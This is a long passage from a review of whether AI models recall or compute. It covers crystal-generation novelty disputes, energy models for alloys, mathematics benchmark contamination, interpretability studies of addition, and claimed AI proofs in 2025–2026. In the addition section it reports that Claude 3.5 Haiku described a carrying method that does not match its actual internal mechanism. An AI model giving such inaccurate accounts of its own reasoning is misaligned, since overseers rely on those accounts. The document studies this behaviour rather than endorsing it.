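The paper that introduced it, by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, at first counted a crystal as new if it was missing from a large reference set. The published peer reviews show that a referee cited Leeman and colleagues and called this definition "certainly not enough". Zeni and colleagues responded by adding 117,652 disordered crystals to the 850,384 ordered ones in the reference set. They also wrote a matching program that allows for disorder. It treats elements a and b as able to share a site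 if

$$|\chi_a - \chi_b| \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2\,|r_a - r_b|}{r_a + r_b} < 0.3,$$

where χ is an element's electronegativity (how strongly its atoms attract electrons) and r is its atomic radius. About 95% of the pairs that share sites in the disordered ICSD crystals meet both conditions. When two elements could share a site, the program mixes them across their sites before comparing the crystals.

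The stricter check slightly lowered the share of a million generated crystals that counted as new, from 68% to 61%. But in a search for strong magnets, only 59 of the 248 candidates previously counted as stable, new and distinct still qualified. The check classed the other 189 as known crystals or duplicates of other candidates.

The count also depends on the definition of stability. Zeni and colleagues count a crystal as stable if it is within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. A referee also objected that requiring a distance of 0 would cut the number of stable crystals by a factor of 25. The team replied that only 8% of the training crystals would meet that standard, so a model that imitates its training data should not be expected to meet it often.

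### TaCr2O6 and a compound from 1971

To show that a laboratory could make one of MatterGen's crystals, the team generated 32,768 candidates with requested values of the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. They removed candidates that lacked oxygen, were unstable or matched the reference set. From the final 75, experts chose four that looked practical to make. The laboratory succeeded in making one, TaCr2O6, which MatterGen had generated for a target bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). Its calculated energy was 0.024 eV per atom above the hull.

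In the sample, tantalum and chromium shared sites at random, so the team described it as a disordered version, Ta1/3Cr2/3O2. Four measurements gave an average bulk modulus of 158 GPa and a maximum of 169 GPa.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this was a known compound, Ta1/2Cr1/2O2. Chemists first reported it in 1971, and another group published its structure in 1972. Both crystals have the structure of rutile, a titanium oxide mineral. The published structures look different because the arrangement of oxygen atoms around each metal atom seems to be stretched in a different direction in each. After one structure is rotated by 90°, the oxygen positions differ by 0.008 of the unit cell's width, which is within the measurement error. The dimensions of the two cells differ by less than 1%.

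The 1972 structure was in MatterGen's reference set as entry 956681. Juelsholt also found three ordered versions of the same compound in the training data under the formula TaCrO4. All three had the rutile framework, with tantalum and chromium in fixed positions.

Juelsholt then reanalysed the team's X-ray measurements. Zeni and colleagues had compared them with several alternatives, including TaCrO4, but had tested that compound only in a structure other than rutile. When Juelsholt started from the rutile version, the error score of the fit fell from 3.6 to 1.5. The estimated composition was Ta0.43Cr0.57O2, which is closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. The original analysis had set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the metals.

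The new composition is also uncertain. Juelsholt's fit needed a correction for the X-ray instrument, but the MatterGen paper does not give the instrument's details. He recommends measuring the sample again.

The recipe can't show which analysis is right. The starting powders contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, and both analyses found some separate chromium oxide in the product. Tantalum should make up about 34% of the metal atoms in the main compound if this oxide was 2% of the product's weight, as Zeni and colleagues estimated, or about 40% if it was 10%, as Juelsholt estimated. Each analysis is therefore roughly consistent with its own estimate of the leftover oxide.

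Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Did the model copy, or did the check fail?

A false claim of discovery can come from a model that copies its training data, a novelty check that misses a match, or a weak definition of "new". Better training might fix the first problem but wouldn't fix the other two.

Much of the disagreement over TaCr2O6 is about what counts as a new compound. Zeni and colleagues call it an open question whether crystals with different proportions of interchangeable elements are distinct, and they choose to count them as distinct. By that rule TaCr2O6 was new, and Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported its exact composition. But he objects that tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions, so anyone could name endless unreported compositions. He would count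 a new one as important if it opened up an unexplored range or had better properties.

TaCr2O6 meets neither condition. Chemists had already studied this range, and the known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than any value measured for the new sample. Juelsholt's standard is more useful for judging whether a model can find something that chemists would not have found by making small adjustments to a known compound.

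The novelty check probably never compared TaCr2O6 with the 1972 compound. The program compares a generated crystal with a disordered one only if the proportions of each element are within 10%, and tantalum fills a third of the metal sites in TaCr2O6 but half of them in the 1972 compound. It also compares ordered crystals only if their formulas match, which excludes the TaCrO4 entries. Juelsholt attributes the missed match partly to the arbitrary choice of unit cell, which made the two structures look different until he rotated one, but the program's rules seem to be a simpler explanation.

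A novelty check can also fail because its database is incomplete. Another of the four crystals chosen for the laboratory was Cr2MoO6, which chemists had made at high pressure and reported in 1978. The program passed it as new because the ICSD did not list it, but a referee recognized it.

The evidence that MatterGen copied is weaker than the subtitle of Juelsholt's paper, *MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset*, suggests. Entry 956681 is disordered, and MatterGen generates only ordered crystals, so it can't have reproduced that entry exactly. The ordered TaCrO4 entries have a different composition. But Juelsholt notes that the training data also included a rutile-type Ta2CrO6, and swapping its two metals gives the formula TaCr2O6. MatterGen may have learned to swap similar elements in structures from its training data, which would be a useful heuristic rather than copying.

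One compound can't show how often this happens, especially one left after so much filtering. The experts looked for available ingredients and sensible arrangements of neighbouring atoms, which probably favoured compounds similar to known ones.

There is better evidence that MatterGen can go beyond its training examples. Zeni and colleagues report that, without a target, it generated up to 2,500 ordered and 8,250 disordered ICSD structures that were not in its training data. Cr2MoO6 is a similar case, a real compound missing even from the reference set. However, many of these rediscovered compounds may closely resemble structures in the training data. Those in the magnet search included iron–nickel and iron–cobalt alloys, which chemists can make in many slightly different proportions.

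Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions and found only some iron-based oxides. One was Mn5Fe3O8, which MatterGen predicted with manganese and iron in fixed positions. Its cell is almost exactly two stacked cells of a disordered crystal with the rock-salt structure. If the predicted cell were 2% taller, the predicted and disordered crystals would give identical X-ray patterns. Zeni and colleagues had already said that these oxides were probably ordered versions of disordered crystals.

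To test for copying, researchers could measure how much each crystal MatterGen generates differs from the most similar one in its training data, and do the same for crystals made by simple element swaps. If MatterGen's stable crystals differed no more than the swapped ones, it would have little advantage over swapping. Researchers could also retrain it without any oxides that contain both tantalum and chromium, then check whether it still generated the rutile structure for those oxides.

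### Predicting the energies of unfamiliar alloys

Systems such as GNoME that screen large numbers of candidates rely on models that predict energies. These models learn from DFT calculations and reproduce them with a tiny fraction of the computation. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested 14 of them on about 1.45 million ordered crystals, nearly all of them alloys, from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on.

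Different databases often contain the same crystal, so the researchers also compared the test crystals with public versions of each model's training data. They called a crystal familiar if it had a match there and novel if it didn't. For the four models trained on both the Materials Project and a larger database called Alexandria, 48% of the alloys were familiar, compared with about 2% for the five older models trained on smaller datasets.

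Eight of the newer models were trained mainly on OMat24, a collection of 118 million DFT calculations. Their average errors were 16–29 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom on familiar crystals and 5–12 meV higher on novel ones. For comparison, independent DFT databases disagree with one another by 16–30 meV on average. The five older models' errors rose much more on novel crystals, by 33–78 meV.

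Novel crystals were harder partly because they were more often far above the hull, where every model did worse. When Hart and Pursley compared familiar and novel crystals at the same distance from the hull and with the same number of elements, the newer models' errors were still 4–11 meV larger on the novel ones, so familiarity helps a little. But within 100 meV of the hull, where chemists would look for compounds to make, the difference was only 0.5–3 meV.

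Memorization does not explain why the models with the most training data did best, because they also had the lowest errors on novel crystals. Hart and Pursley checked this more directly with compounds from a third database, OQMD, some of which were also in Alexandria but in none of the other training data. If the four models trained on Alexandria had memorized the shared compounds, they should have done unusually well on them compared with models trained on OMat24 alone. Hart and Pursley found no such advantage, and their data rule out one of 1 meV per atom or more.

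The same test did find that older models benefited from training on the test compounds. Those trained only on the Materials Project had an advantage of 5–15 meV on its compounds, so the lack of an advantage for Alexandria is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test.

The models were sometimes more accurate than the database used as the reference. Hart and Pursley looked for crystals on which eight models' predictions agreed closely with one another but differed sharply from the values in AFLOW. Another database, Alexandria, contained 3,794 of these crystals, and its values agreed with the predictions for 83% of them. Agreement was still 80% with only six older models, just one of which had trained on part of Alexandria.

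In the other 643 cases, the two databases agreed and the models were all wrong. About two thirds of these crystals contained a heavy, heat-resistant metal such as tungsten or tantalum. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, particularly if they trained on the same data.

For many compositions, AFLOW contains several structures, and the researchers tested whether models could pick the one with the lowest energy. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A memorized typical energy for each composition would not distinguish between these structures, so the model must have used the arrangement of the atoms, though it could have combined what it learned from similar arrangements.

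Most of the novel crystals had the same composition as a crystal in the training data but a different structure. Hart and Pursley say that a truly out-of-distribution test is nearly impossible with databases this large. The results are good evidence that the newer models can handle new arrangements of familiar metals, but much weaker evidence about how they handle new kinds of chemistry. The benchmark also hardly covers compounds such as oxides.

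A harder test would be to remove whole elements or structure types from the training data and retrain the models. Removing an element may be unfair, because many models learn a separate set of numbers for each element. A model trained without tantalum could not have learned how tantalum differs from other metals, so its failure would not show that it normally relies on recall.

A fairer test would remove one structure type from the training data, or every compound that combines two particular elements, while keeping plenty of other examples of each. The model would then have the information it needed but would have to combine it in a new way. Nourollah and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small molecules, using carboxylic acids, and the models failed.

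## Do language models calculate or recite in mathematics?

A language model's training data can include published mathematics problems and their solutions, so a model that solves such a problem may have calculated the answer or recalled it. Researchers first tested for recall with school arithmetic, because it is easy to write new problems that need exactly the same steps as old ones.

### Old problems with new numbers

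In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and tried the resulting 5,000 new questions on 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that looks relevant but isn't. For example, two of the models subtracted five kiwis when a problem about Oliver picking kiwis on three days mentioned that five of Sunday's were smaller than average.

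Four of the models show the range of results, given here as the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. But even taken at face value, the drops for new numbers are too small for recall of particular answers to explain much of the models' success. Gemma2-9B still solved 79% of the new questions, though it may have used stored methods for familiar types of problem.

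The drops are also uncertain, because each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 points among the 50 sets of new questions. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* criticized the statistics of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The new questions contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, and the effect disappeared in four of the eight once the researchers controlled for this. For another model, Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral were the only two for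 which the researchers could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect small drops. In the original study, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new questions. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so a few unusually easy ones could have produced much of that agreement.

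The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops, but those have another explanation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 repeat of the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant remarks, so a language model wrote new ones. With all 945 remarks included, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. A different language model judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant, and on those accuracy fell by at most 2 points. One of the rejected remarks mentioned that the goods had been on sale for €12 each last month, which could reasonably leave a reader unsure which price to use.

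A language model did the filtering, so it may have kept the remarks that language models most easily ignore. But when a more lenient judge kept 36% of the remarks, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

### Finishing a problem from its first half

A more direct test for contamination is to show a model the beginning of a problem and ask it to continue. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model trained for mathematics, using MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed the text of 20% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination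 (AIME), but none from the 2025 exam.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern in several sizes of Qwen2.5, and low scores for Llama 3.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. It must have recalled something, because it couldn't calculate an answer without knowing the question. But it may have recalled only the rest of the question and then calculated the answer. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a related Qwen model first completes the problem and then works through a solution.

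The contamination helped to explain why reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when researchers rewarded the model at random or for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic expressions, which could not have been in the model's original training data, and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that the random and incorrect rewards had prompted the model to retrieve what it had memorized.

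The model at first did badly on input in a chat format, and part of its gain on MATH-500 came simply from getting used to that format during training. The two experiments also differ in more than contamination, because evaluating a string of fractions is a different kind of task from solving a competition problem.

### Answers without written working

In their January 2026 study of edited school problems, Liu and colleagues also cut the models' written working short at various points and made them answer immediately. In English, the largest model often gave the right answer before that answer had appeared in its working. On a scale where 1 means the model was always right, however early its working was cut, it scored 0.75 on school problems but only 0.18 on AIME problems.

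The model could have been calculating internally or recalling the answers to the school problems. The tests with edited questions suggest a mixture, with more calculation than recall in English. Those tests counted a model as repeating the original answer if any of its ten attempts matched it, even if the model recalculated in the other nine.

The *MemoReason* benchmark (2026) replaced real people and places in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions that required reasoning about the text. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did worse, and on arithmetic questions the drop was significant for six, at 4.7–7.2%. When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse overall. This is what we would expect if models sometimes answered from what they remembered about the real case.

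Sensitivity to wording is harder to interpret. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes of phrasing lowered accuracy by up to 42% in some cases and raised it by up to 35% in others. If models had simply memorized the original wording, new wording should hardly ever help. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticizes most tests for applying each kind of change at a single strength and reporting only how far accuracy fell. Such tests can't show whether a model fails gradually or suddenly, or what it does when it fails.

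The specific wrong answer a model gives can be more informative than a drop in its score. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, tested small models on 164 competition problems, each made unsolvable by an added condition that contradicted the rest. One model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. Recall would produce that answer, but so would calculating from the original conditions and overlooking the added one.

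To separate these, the researchers checked whether another small model missed more contradictions in problems whose text it predicted more accurately, a rough sign of familiarity. It did, but the correlation was only 0.26, and differences in length explained part of it.

### The FrontierMath score

The strongest models are far beyond these tests. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mostly unpublished problems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

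A model can hardly recite the answer to a problem that isn't in its training data, so a score this high is strong evidence that it didn't look up whole solutions. The score doesn't show how the model combined known methods, or how different the problems were from published ones. Researchers have to look inside a model to see how it combines methods, and they have mostly done so with much smaller models.

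### Looking for stored answers inside Qwen

Qwen2.5 memorized part of MATH-500, so it is a good model in which to look for recall. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with bad rewards. They treated questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterward as leaked. When they restored the original weights of one type of component in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. They concluded that these layers trigger the retrieval of memorized answers.

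Another of their results is hard to fit into this account. On a benchmark called MinervaMath, which they also treated as contaminated, the same change lowered accuracy from 88% to 72%. But Wu and colleagues had found that the original model could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each. So these layers may hold other things the model learned in training, besides a trigger for stored answers.

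Yan and colleagues also ran a more selective test, in which they weakened 50 units in layer 19 only for questions that a probe flagged as seeming to depend on recall. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the model then got 19 wrong again. The probe flagged none of the LiveMathBench questions. The test seems to detect some recall, but most of the gains remained, either because they came from something else or because the model had also stored answers elsewhere.

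### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have traced how language models do short sums in more detail than any other part of mathematics. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features influenced which others.

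The model first represents each number in several ways at once. For 36, some features respond to the exact number, some to any number of about that size, and some to any number ending in 6. The calculation then splits into two paths:

1. **The size of the sum.** Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of about 92.
2. **The last digit.** A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

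Later features combine the two paths. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can be rough, as long as it is less than 5 away from the true sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It probably learned this explanation from written descriptions of arithmetic. The method is correct, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model.

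### Heuristics or trigonometry?

In an earlier study from 2024, Nikankin and colleagues, who found the unit for results between 150 and 180, traced most of a model's accuracy on simple arithmetic to a small set of such units. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single robust algorithm or memorized sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the rotating dials of the network that learned modular addition. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and described the internal state for a number a as

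$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with a, and each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial. As a increases, the combined path is a kind of helix. The models appear to add by combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Activation patching supported this, because replacing a number's internal state with the fitted helix preserved much of the model's ability to add.

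These accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. On the dial with period 10, 36 sits at 6 and 59 sits at 9, and adding the turns gives 5, the last digit of 95. The steadily growing entry and the dial with period 100 give the size of the sum. A unit that is active for results between 150 and 180, or for results ending in 5, could be responding to one part of the helix. But the studies used different models, so they don't show that any one model works in all these ways.

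In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) examined where Llama-3-8B calculates sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. For nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced the internal state at each number with its average over many other sums that had the same number in the same place, which removed all information about the rest of the sum. They then let the final position in the text receive information from other positions in only two layers. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the additions that the full model could do, so the essential calculation takes place late and at the final position.

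The full model got 99.4% of these additions right. There are about a million of them, so a table of complete sums would have to be very large. But the model doesn't have a general rule for addition and subtraction either. It got 93.2% of problems of the form A + B − C right but only 29.6% of those of the form A − B + C, and a model with such a rule should do about equally well on both. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, scored above 95% on both forms, so the weakness probably comes from the training rather than the network's design.

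Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar sequence in an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Middle layers move information about the numbers and the plus sign to the final position, and later layers build the result. The right answer became the leading candidate around layers 32 to 34 for small sums, but only in the last layer, 44, for larger ones. The model might have recalled the small sums and calculated the large ones, or it might have calculated both and needed more layers for the harder ones. On problems with three numbers, it was right at most 12% of the time.

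### Does a small table count as recall?

The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a lookup table. It stores the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and nothing suggests that the model works this out each time. A complete table of last digits has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the two digits doesn't matter. Such a table, together with a rough estimate of the sum, is enough for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

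Whether this is recall depends on whether we mean the last digit or the whole sum. The 5 comes from a stored entry, but the model could get 95 right without ever having seen 36 + 59. The table and the estimate together compress the data by Freeborn's test, because they are much shorter than a list of all the sums. Children who learn to add also memorize the sums of single digits, and we would still call their long addition a calculation.

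The best evidence that the table is part of a general mechanism is that the model reuses it. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that don't mention addition. In one, the model had to predict the year of a volume of a scientific journal, which it could do by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Having memorized "36+59=95" as a string of symbols would not help with that prediction.

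The loss-curvature edit damaged arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether a model uses a table or a dial, because the edit could damage either. A direct test would be to train a model on text that never adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. If the model then failed on all such sums but could do other sums it hadn't seen, it would be relying on a table. If it succeeded, it would have learned something more like the dial. Removing all such sums from ordinary text would be difficult, so it would be more practical to train a small model on artificial data.

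### Which documents shape the answers?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to study this question through the training data. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

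For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 37% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method, for example with a formula or code that calculates a slope. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others, whereas factual questions shared few influential documents.

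We would expect this pattern if the models had learned procedures from many examples, but it doesn't show how general those procedures are. A model that had stored the slope formula and inserted new numbers would produce the same rankings, though the formula itself works for any two points on a line that isn't vertical. The 5 million documents were also only a small sample of the training data, so the models could have learned some answers from documents outside the sample.

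Later work suggests that models' internal activity also reflects the method they use. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight open models solve 3,800 problems and grouped the solutions by the models' activation patterns. Two language models judged that the solutions shared a specific approach, such as checking every case, in 77–82% of these groups, compared with 6–11% of randomly assembled ones. Asking for a different approach to the same problem usually moved the solution to another group, but rewording the problem usually didn't.

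However, the researchers recorded these patterns while each model processed the text of its own solution. Two solutions that check every case contain similar phrases, and similar text produces similar activations. Rewording a problem may leave the solution's text much the same. The groups could therefore partly reflect the wording of the solutions rather than how the models reached them.

### From short sums to long proofs

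The studies of addition explain how a model produces one number in a single pass through its layers. A long proof takes thousands of passes, and in each one the model reads what it has already written, a process that a map of the circuit for 36 + 59 does not cover. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that much of the work on harder problems depends on this text, since their models could rarely solve AIME problems from only a small part of it.

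Writing more steps may also change which method a model uses. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to write their intermediate results at set intervals. When the researchers disturbed these steps, models with long intervals gave the right final answer more often than models with short ones. The researchers found no sign that the long-interval models had skipped or repaired the disturbed steps, and concluded that they were recognizing the pattern of the problem instead of working through it.

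Proofs also require more reliability than short sums. Llama-3-8B adds two numbers correctly 96.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get 100 sums in a row right about 2% of the time. A model that solves research-level problems must make far fewer errors per step, find and correct its mistakes, or use a program for the arithmetic. Neither a table of last digits nor a set of dials explains how a model would detect a wrong step.

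## Does a new discovery show that a model did more than recall?

A model can't retrieve a proof that is missing from its training data, so a model that proves a new theorem must have done more than copy a stored proof. This argument doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, but it is hard to check that the training data didn't contain a proof. Mathematicians don't know everything that others have written, and outsiders can't search the training data of the leading companies' models.

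Even when a discovery is new, it supports only a limited conclusion about how the model reached it. The parts of a new proof may all be old, and a person may have supplied the idea that joined them. Suppose a proof combines five of the 10,000 lemmas (smaller proved results) that a model has memorized. There are about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose five, so the model also needs some way to choose. That could be a general method, or a heuristic such as trying lemmas that often appear together in published proofs.

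### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder, Weil described the problems as "open for decades", and his announcement sounded as if GPT-5 had produced its own proofs.

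Bloom objected at once. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in references he "personally was unaware of". On his site, "open" meant only that he hadn't seen a solution. The mathematicians who ran the searches had been using ChatGPT to look for lost solutions.

These ten cases are therefore evidence that the model found the answers in online papers, rather than recalling them from its weights or working them out. The novelty check had missed earlier work, and a critic says the same happened with the crystal TaCr2O6.

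AI tools later helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of that help was also literature search, but in many cases the models combined existing theorems to solve the problem. Bloom had expected something similar from human visitors. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes his hope that modern techniques unknown to Erdős would clear up the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones.

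Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the score doesn't show how the model would do on the hundreds of other open problems on his site.

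### First Proof

Another way to keep answers out of the training data is to use questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. According to United Nations University, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink struggled with many of the questions in early tests that gave them a single attempt.

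Anyone could work on these questions for a week before the solutions came out. The organizers set no rules for how people should take part and didn't grade the results, so a person could have supplied the key step in any answer.

The organizers tightened the design for ten more problems, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), and tested four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were academic teams' programs that called publicly available models: one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Anonymous specialists judged the answers much as journal referees would. According to Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, the proofs also had to cite earlier work correctly.

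Nature reported a top score of 6 out of 10, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* says the best model got six or seven "basically right". The counts may differ because some answers needed revision.

These results are good evidence against recall of whole solutions. The contributors knew they had not posted their answers anywhere, and the organizers reported the failures along with the successes. But with only ten problems, a system that solves six could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

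An unpublished answer can also closely resemble a published one. Research questions usually grow out of published theorems, and some proofs need only a small change to a known argument. It would help if each contributor named the most similar published result, so that readers could compare how close the problems the systems solved, and those they didn't, were to published work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

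The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

Mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so only the proof was new. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge at length on how it was found. By his account, he had found a way to combine two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and he says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

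The proof is based on an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a number system built from polynomials. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an expression vanishes at one point. Multiplicity is easy to use with polynomials because we can differentiate them, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, and Alpöge says this step would astonish other mathematicians most.

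Recent work by other AI systems also contributed. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that used an argument related to Stepanov's, to 16 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide, lists the published results that the proof uses.

Claude can't have retrieved this proof whole, but a person chose the starting analogy and many of the tools were old. It's harder to say how much Claude contributed beyond technical skill. The account of who contributed what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, and from a timeline that Claude helped compile.

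An earlier attempt gives a rough comparison. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but had produced a new partial result that extended earlier mathematicians' ideas. The later success could be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model or results that appeared between the two attempts.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival draft proof of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz says the draft takes a distinct approach and is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready, so it would not have given Claude a finished proof to copy.

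Williams also quotes Terence Tao, who had expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The use of theta lifts in a Stepanov-style argument seems to be such a connection, but Williams says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge how useful it is to other fields.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People seem to have contributed much less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The obvious method is to try all $2^n$ choices. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some fixed c > 0.

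OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where m is the number of conditions. For large n, the second exponent is smaller than cn for any fixed c, because log log n grows more slowly than the square root of log n. So no value of c works.

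Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens "with no human input", and that its researchers then helped Claude improve the presentation. It describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent.

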